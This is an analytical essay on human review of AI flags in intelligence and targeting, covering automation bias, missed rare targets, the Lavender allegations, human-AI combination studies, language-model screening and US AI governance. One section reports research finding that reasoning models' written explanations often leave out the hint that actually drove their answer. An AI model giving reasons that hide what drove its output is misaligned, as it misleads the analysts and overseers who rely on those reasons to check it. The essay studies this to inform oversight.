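The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%, against 4.6% for an adviser still in testing). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description made cadets more willing to follow advice that was no more accurate. The same could happen to analysts who hear that a classifier did well in a held-out test, if the test could not reveal the classifier's shortcut.

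Experts too can abandon a correct judgement when an AI gives them a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 cases, about 7% of all assessments. Whether such advice does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is wrong.

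Experiments with casual participants may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing familiar work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An intelligence analyst may face a similar imbalance in effort if accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation. An agency could create the opposite imbalance by making it easier to discard flags than to report them.

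### Missing rare targets

Analysts who distrust the machine can make a different mistake and discard a real target. SKYNET's better classifier had an estimated precision of 1.1%, so an analyst who discarded every flag without reading it would be right 98.9% of the time. After weeks of reviewing harmless records, an analyst could come to expect every record to be harmless.

Psychologists study the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss uncommon targets, because many screening jobs involve rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of mammography in North America, where three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. In a typical laboratory search task, by contrast, half the images contain a target.

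When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to research cited in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is unlikely to be the only cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and American airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

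In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, twelve observers searched for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything belonging to certain categories. When both types of target were equally common, they missed 9% of the particular objects and 23% of the category targets. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, they missed 5% of the particular objects and 37.5% of the category targets. The category targets were already harder to find, but making them rarer widened the gap. Similarly, an analyst who reads hundreds of records looking for couriers might overlook the one that belongs to a bomb-maker.

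People may miss rare targets for several reasons. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two: people demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and they stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of the images and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

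All these experiments involve looking for objects in images. Analysts who review phone records compare explanations and look for outside evidence, so the percentages may not carry over. But reviewers in both kinds of work expect flags to be false, and this expectation is strongest where precision is lowest.

### Lavender and the time spent on each name

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns the Israeli military's use of software called Lavender in Gaza. Transcend's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It had learned from the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October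 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged about 90% of the selections correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. That check would catch a mistaken identity only if the person was a woman.

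The 90% figure estimates precision, not how many militants Lavender missed, because the sample contained only people the software had selected. If it held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. Precision could be far higher than SKYNET's partly because targets were far more common. The 33,300 correct names would make up about 1.4% of Gaza's population. But a false alarm that leads directly to a bombing does far more harm than one that leads to further investigation.

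The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender did score people on how likely they were to be militants, which the military had denied. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a similar system took from three minutes to five hours. However, the military had reduced the human-derived evidence required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating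 the prediction at all, and another source said that at times the target only had to be male.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and call the reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". This goes too far, since the Post's own sources described cases with almost no checking. The length of the checks may have varied between units and over time.

A lack of staff does not fully explain the short checks. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours in total, and ten minutes on each would take about 6,200. The Post reported that the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers, who could have done the ten-minute checks in about 21 hours each. They had other targets to vet, and examining every name for five hours would have taken each soldier more than 600 hours. But if the reported numbers are right, the army had enough staff to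 spend much more than 20 seconds on each name.

If officers had orders to accept the lists, the case is also poor evidence of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between someone who trusts a machine too much and an organisation whose procedures require that trust. Training individual officers to be sceptical would do little to change such procedures.

Nearly all the people who described Lavender were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check the sample behind the 90% figure, how long reviews usually took, or how many people died because of a wrong score. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on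 faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Sharing the machine's assumption

More time does not help an analyst catch errors caused by a mistaken belief that he shares with the people who labelled the training data. According to the Post, Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israeli software could not tell coded conversations from ones about fruit. Suppose an agency had labelled every mention of watermelons as suspicious. A classifier trained on those labels would flag a greengrocer, and an analyst who had learned the same rule would read the greengrocer's messages carefully and confirm the flag.

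The aircraft experiments could not reveal this kind of mistake because participants had a reliable guide to the correct answer, whereas in intelligence work the guide may be wrong. A second analyst with the same training would probably agree with the first, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Human review may have failed to expose an error in Lavender. Fortune reports that the system's training data included some Palestinian civil defence workers, who do rescue work and may have no military role. If the people checking a sample of its results also counted these workers as militants, they would have missed the error. In an invented example, the checkers approve 900 of 1,000 marked people, but 150 of the 900 are civil defence workers. The reported precision is 90%, but only 75% of the marked people are fighters. There is no public record of how the checkers defined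 a militant.

An agency can look for shared assumptions by giving a sample of confirmed flags to people outside the original team, such as a regional specialist who knows how greengrocers talk. It can also ask reviewers what evidence would have led them to reject each flag. If they cannot think of any, their confirmation is weak evidence that the flag is correct.

### Targets that never reach a reviewer

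Even a perfect reviewer cannot recover a target the software didn't flag. If a classifier misses a share m of the targets and reviewers wrongly discard a share r of those it flags, then:

share of targets found = (1 − m)(1 − r)

With a 50% miss rate, SKYNET would flag 50 of the 100 couriers assumed earlier, so even perfect reviewers would find only 50. If reviewers missed 40% of those 50, as people can when searching for rare objects, they would find 30.

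Reviewers may never learn about the other 50 couriers, and retraining the classifier on the reviewers' verdicts would not reveal them either. A low false alarm rate after review could therefore make the system look better while it kept missing the same kind of courier.

Relying on software can also make people less likely to look for problems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in aviation and monitoring work, automation bias leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this because participants always gave their own answer first.

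The Post describes a possible real case from before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An experienced Israeli analyst found the group's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with her unit's senior commanders in time. Two former senior officers said that the unit's emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could warn commanders directly, and that this contributed to the surprise. They were judging in hindsight, and the intelligence failure had other possible causes. But the case shows why an agency needs a way to act on warnings that did not come from its software.

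### When people are the weaker judge

People may correct the machine too seldom, but they can also override it when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

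Psychologists have compared human judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well, and found that formulas were usually at least as accurate as trained professionals. A later review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although people did better in a minority of the studies. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts.

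Meehl also described an exception. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Analysts who find the broadcasts that explain a reporter's travels are in a similar position. However, people may see such exceptions where there are none and override the formula too often. These studies relied on known outcomes, which intelligence agencies often lack, so they do not show that a classifier trained on seven couriers would beat an experienced analyst.

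Combining people and software does not automatically combine their strengths. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

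| Comparison | Difference (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did well when people outperformed the AI. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

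Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad. Results varied widely between experiments, and this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The meta-analysis does not settle whether an agency should review its flags. It excluded tasks that people or AI could not do alone, so it does not cover the initial screening of 55 million phone records, which no team of analysts could read. It also compared performance only on the measures the experimenters chose, which leaves out the value of having someone who can answer for a decision. Its findings are more relevant to the second stage, when an analyst judges a flagged record. Review should help at that stage if analysts can find evidence that the classifier lacks, but it could make the results worse if they have only the features the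 classifier used and 20 seconds to look at them.

An alternative is to divide the work between the software and the analyst in advance. The software could rank the records and check them for duplicate identities, while the analyst judges whether a journalist's work explains his travel. Only three of the 106 experiments tested a fixed division like this. Their average gain was small (g = 0.22), and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect or a loss.

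### Designing a better review

Agencies could ask analysts to record a judgement before they see the score. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments did this, and some still abandoned correct answers. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order matters. Recording an initial judgement at least lets a supervisor count how often the score changed an analyst's mind and check whether the change was right.

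Hiding the score is not enough if analysts know that every record they see has already been flagged. Mixing in unflagged records would remove this clue, but analysts would then examine more innocent people's data.

Adding test cases with known answers could help reviewers miss fewer rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That change was to give people short bursts of searches with many targets, followed by feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly did not help.

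In the SKYNET example, about 50 of the 4,450 phones flagged at the lower false alarm rate would belong to couriers. Adding about 440 test cases would raise the share of targets to 10% and, at ten minutes each, take analysts another 73 hours. The agency could also use the test cases to measure how often analysts miss a target. But with so few real couriers to copy, it would have to invent most of the test cases, and analysts might learn to recognise the invented records by some artificial detail, as a classifier learns a shortcut.

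Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. An agency that rewarded analysts for finding couriers would have to watch for an increase in false alarms.

Sampling unflagged records is the most direct way to find what the classifier missed, but couriers are so rare that a random sample will usually contain none. An agency could instead sample records that scored just below the threshold, which should contain more couriers, but this would miss any courier the classifier scored very low.

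The agency could estimate the miss rate with less work by checking, whenever an informant or an arrest revealed a courier, whether the classifier had already flagged his phone. If the classifier had missed eight out of 20 such couriers, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of courier that informants and arrests reveal.

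Limiting each analyst's caseload would make proper checks possible, but there is only weak evidence that extra time alone prevents mistakes. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, although their errors seemed to become larger. That comparison used a small set of cases and no formal statistical test. Extra time is probably most useful when analysts must spend it on a specific task, such as finding a second source. The Israeli rule set such a task by requiring two pieces of human-derived evidence, until the military relaxed it.

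Showing analysts an explanation of the score may not improve their review. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Explanation methods can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If the software highlights "frequent travel" as the reason for a flag, an analyst who already thinks couriers travel a lot may become more confident in the flag without learning anything new about the person.

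According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. The SABLE SPEAR project came close to this by requiring the contractor to cite evidence for each finding. An analyst can open a cited advertisement and check whether it offers fentanyl, whereas a list of influential features mostly describes how the classifier reached its score.

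## Whether language models can do the interpreting

SKYNET's classifier scored each phone on 80 numbers without receiving any messages, and analysts had to work out what explained those numbers. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process the messages themselves, summarise them and give reasons for a flag. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how commercial models gained clearance for classified information after July 2025 and spread quickly through American defence and intelligence agencies.

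### Reading whole messages

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of general text. This stage, called pretraining, rewards the model for picking up grammar, facts and the way people usually talk about weddings, debts or deliveries. Further training makes it follow instructions. An agency can then screen messages without a single labelled courier:

1. Write an instruction that describes what couriers do and what would count as evidence.
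2. Supply a person's messages, with any background the agency holds.
3. Ask for innocent and hostile explanations, and for the passages that support each.
4. Ask for a score, and flag everyone above a threshold.

This eases the shortage of examples. An agency with messages from seven confirmed couriers could keep all seven for testing, whereas the SKYNET team had to use its seven for training too. Seven is still a very small test. If the model caught all of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from zero to 41%.

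Whole messages also contain evidence that a list of features leaves out. A language model could clear the greengrocer in the earlier example, who was flagged for mentioning watermelons, by using the rest of the conversation, such as a price per kilo or a complaint about bruised fruit. Even critics accept this is an advance. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, writes in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that language models can interpret colloquial and allusive language that earlier tools could process only in isolation.

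The claim that only people can think of rival explanations is therefore much weaker for language models than it was for SKYNET. Given Ahmad Zaidan's travel and contacts, a model could easily suggest that he was a reporter, partly because pretraining text is full of news. It would have less information about an obscure local reporter. Pretraining text probably also includes years of coverage of the leaked slide that listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, and a model might treat that repetition as independent confirmation.

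### What an agency can test

Couriers remain just as rare when software screens whole messages, so most flags could still be false alarms. Pretraining also does not supply confirmed answers to test against. Patel argues that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the flag was wrong or something else prevented the attack. If it fails to flag an attacker, nobody can tell whether there was a sign to find. This objection is strong against predicting attacks but weaker for questions about the present, such as whether a man carries messages for a militant group, because an arrest or an informant sometimes settles them.

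False alarms are easier to measure than misses. An agency could run the model on 100,000 messages from volunteers and count the flags, although volunteers may not write like the people it screens. To estimate misses, the agency would probably have to make up courier messages or have another model generate them. A high score on these might show only that the screening model recognises stock phrases or machine-written text.

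### Dialect, names and languages

A language model can learn shortcuts before an agency gives it any data, because pretraining text links some dialects, names and topics with crime. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave several models a defendant's words in either African American English or Standard American English and asked for a verdict. On average, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When asked to sentence a murderer to life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

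Dialect is not evidence of guilt, so these gaps are a clear sign of a shortcut. The newest model tested was GPT-4, and later models may have smaller gaps. Still, nobody chose this shortcut or put it into a labelled training set, so an agency that checked only its own data would not find it. Topic could have a similar effect. Militants, reporters and aid workers all write about al-Qaeda, and a model that responds to the subject will flag all of them.

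Stress tests that change one detail suit this problem well. Suppose fluent speakers rewrite 10,000 harmless messages in a regional dialect without changing their meaning, and the model flags 20 of the originals and 60 of the rewritten versions. At those rates, it would flag about 2,000 of a million harmless messages in the standard language and about 6,000 of a million in the dialect. The agency can discover this disparity without data on confirmed couriers, but only if it thinks to test the dialect.

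The model may also misinterpret the language. Pretraining text contains far more English than Pashto or Balochi, and families and gangs may use slang that nobody has written down publicly. An average error rate can hide these failures. If a model misses 10% of relevant messages in a widely written language and 60% in a local dialect, and the dialect accounts for a tenth of the relevant messages in the test, the overall miss rate is 15%, but the rate for a network whose members all use the dialect is 60%.

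### Reasons that may not explain the score

A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever drove a score, even when it appears to explain that score, because the model produces both by the same process of predicting words.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that a model's reasoning is honest.

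The metadata hint resembles the timestamp format that could identify a courier's record. A model could base its judgment on the timestamp and then write a paragraph citing suspicious travel as the reason. The experiment is limited because both models are more than a year old and multiple-choice questions are unlike intercepted messages. It still shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

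Fluent explanations may also make analysts less careful. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. She adds that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. An analyst who asks for five explanations of a trip will get five, even if the evidence supports none of them.

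It is safer to treat the model's reasons as leads to check. An analyst can open a quoted message to confirm that it exists and that the model interpreted it correctly. An engineer can delete the quoted passage and score the record again. If the score stays the same, the passage probably did not raise it, unless another message contains the same information.

American sourcing rules similarly require analysts to document where each claim in a finished report comes from and to separate what they know from what they infer. Patel doubts that a language model can meet this standard, because it generates text from patterns across its training data and may answer the same question differently the next time. She acknowledges that retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model draws on a chosen set of documents and cites them, is a partial remedy, but says its effectiveness in intelligence work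 is unproven.

Her doubt is reasonable, though it applies more to a model that answers from memory than to one that quotes messages the analyst can open. Citations can still be wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists checked about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Those assistants searched the open web, so a system limited to an agency's own files might do better.

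### What a summary leaves out

Few analysts could read everything on a suspect's phone, so a summary saves a great deal of time. It also determines what the analyst knows about the messages. Reading the cited passages will expose a false statement in the summary, but it won't reveal a message that the summary left out.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The equivalent in intelligence work would be a summary that changes "PROB" Zaidan to Zaidan, and so omits the analyst's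 doubt about who owned the phone.

Omissions add another stage at which an agency can lose a target. If a classifier misses a share m of targets, summaries omit the decisive detail for a share s of those it flags, and reviewers wrongly discard a share r of the rest, then:

share of targets found = (1 − m)(1 − s)(1 − r)

In the earlier example, reviewers found 30 of the 100 couriers. If summaries hid the decisive detail in a tenth of the flagged cases, the reviewers would find 27.

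An agency can check whether a model's summaries omit anything serious by having analysts read the originals behind a random sample. If they found no serious omission in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be about 1%. The rate could be higher for real threats, because almost all of the 300 would concern innocent people and a model may be more likely to omit a coded remark, which looks trivial.

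### What officials and critics expect

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expected AI "coworkers" to help with basic tasks, and he expected officers to eventually manage teams of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). Government Executive's article of the same title (2026) includes more of the quotation, in which he said the software would "help draft key judgments".

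Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Whoever drafts them chooses which explanation comes first and how certain it sounds, and those choices are a large part of interpretation. An analyst can rewrite the draft, but people often defer to a machine's suggestion. Ellis's distinction between thinking and helping is therefore hard to maintain.

The CIA may already have used AI to do the interpreting once. Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the past year and that Ellis said people would keep making the important decisions. One report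 is little evidence of how accurate such reports would be if the agency produced them routinely.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that using these models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check". The rest of his sentence, quoted by ExecutiveGov, is about complying with the law. An analyst could confirm that the NSA was entitled to read a message and still accept a model's wrong interpretation of it, so his promise offers limited reassurance about accuracy.

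Other proposals would give software more of the work. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes combining human expertise with AI so that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. For most conclusions, no one would then have time to read the underlying messages first. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* gives a more optimistic view of the analyst's role. It predicts that AI tools will let analysts quickly carry out and record every step, including the hypotheses they considered and the biases they weighed in their sources, so that a searchable log could replace the finished report. That would make mistakes easier to trace, provided the log showed what the analyst did and not only reasons that a model wrote afterwards.

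The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, defends moving quickly, saying that the agency cannot wait for "a risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that every screening method carries risk, including the old ones. But correcting course depends on noticing errors, and an agency may never learn about the targets it missed.

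### Rules written for slower tools

Civil-liberties writers object to the loss of privacy as well as to mistakes, and a more accurate model would make that loss worse. Guariglia (2026) warned in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that AI can assemble scattered personal data into an intimate portrait of someone's politics, religion, health and sex life.

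Patel argues that language models also weaken the rules that protect Americans whose messages the NSA collects while targeting foreigners. She identifies three:

- Retention: agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. A model could write such justifications in enormous numbers.
- Masking: reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and analysts must ask to see the name. A model could infer it from the details in several reports, without a request.
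- Querying: some rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address. A model searches by meaning, so it could answer a question about who is organising a protest without anyone entering a name.

If a model produced 10,000 retention justifications a day, an official signing them for eight hours would have about three seconds for each. Patel shows that the existing trigger for the querying rule would not work, but an agency could log every instruction to a model and every record the model opened. It could also apply the rule whenever an answer identified an American. Patel discusses technical remedies for unreliable output, but the government has not disclosed whether it uses any of them.

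Scott (2026) called on Congress in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* to restrict the use of AI on Americans' data before renewing Section 702, the law behind one of these collection programmes. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under earlier court approvals.

### The 2024 framework and Memorandum 11

Until June 2026, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) gave American agencies detailed instructions on several of these risks. It accompanied a memorandum by President Biden. President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11.

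| | 2024 framework | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Agencies had to assess the data used to train, test and run a system, and record whether they covered the real-world inputs it might meet | No specific duty |
| Testing | A realistic test before use and, where practicable, an evaluation by people outside the development team | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification; standard methods due within 120 days |
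| Automation bias | Agencies had to develop training and other processes against over-reliance | No mention; a new curriculum must cover AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Reports that rely only on AI | Banned unless they carried a clear warning | No specific rule |
| Accountability | Clear human accountability for decisions that used AI | Commanders, directors and agency heads answer for civil liberties and privacy |

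The framework required an agency that bought a commercial model and could not see its training data to obtain a description of that data from the supplier. Memorandum 11, by contrast, mentions "data pipelines and labeling systems" only in defining the technology that agencies must secure or, in foreign countries, study.

The framework was weaker than it appears in the table. Its duties on data, testing and over-reliance applied only to "high-impact" uses, which included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect their safety or liberty. An agency might have argued that a flag that only sent a record to an analyst was not a high-impact use. Officials could also grant renewable waivers of up to a year for requirements that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

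Memorandum 11's testing requirements are broader because they cover all the AI that national security agencies adopt. The memorandum also requires "robust" systems and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which in principle covers a classifier moved from one country to another. It does not require agencies to look for shortcuts or compare error rates between groups, which the framework required for high-impact uses.

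EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says Memorandum 11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That criticism is fair on data quality and automation bias but too harsh on testing. A more detailed governance policy, which was due by 3 September 2026, could restore some of what the memorandum removed. Under the memorandum, that policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI.

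### Two reasons to keep a person

People may be needed because they make the results more accurate, or because someone must answer for the decision. Officials often give both reasons, but a test could disprove only the one about accuracy.

When an analyst reviews a model's yes-or-no judgements, accuracy improves only if more than half of the analyst's changes are right. Suppose a model judges 1,000 flagged records and is right about 950, and an analyst overrules it on 100. If 40 of those changes fix mistakes and 60 create them, the number of correct judgements falls to 930. An agency could measure whether review helps by comparing the model alone, analysts alone and analysts who use the model on old cases whose answers later became clear. If the model alone did best on cases like those it would be used on, accuracy would be no reason to keep the analyst.

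The agency would also have to count false accusations and missed leads separately, because preventing 40 false accusations may justify missing 60 more leads if an accusation could put someone in prison.

A model's high test score does not provide accountability. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A minister who cannot listen to an intercepted call has to rely on someone else's account of it, and may need to ask that person why the evidence points to one man and not his brother. If the account is careless, the service can discipline its author. A person wrongly placed on a watch list also needs someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

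That does not mean an analyst must read every record. Memorandum 11 makes agency heads accountable, and a director could take responsibility for a system that worked with very little review. But a director cannot explain thousands of judgements, so when a flag could lead to an arrest or a strike, someone closer to the case must be accountable for it. That person needs access to the original messages, the power to reject the model's conclusion and enough time to read the messages, because an official who signs a justification every three seconds can be blamed for a mistake but has no real chance to prevent it.
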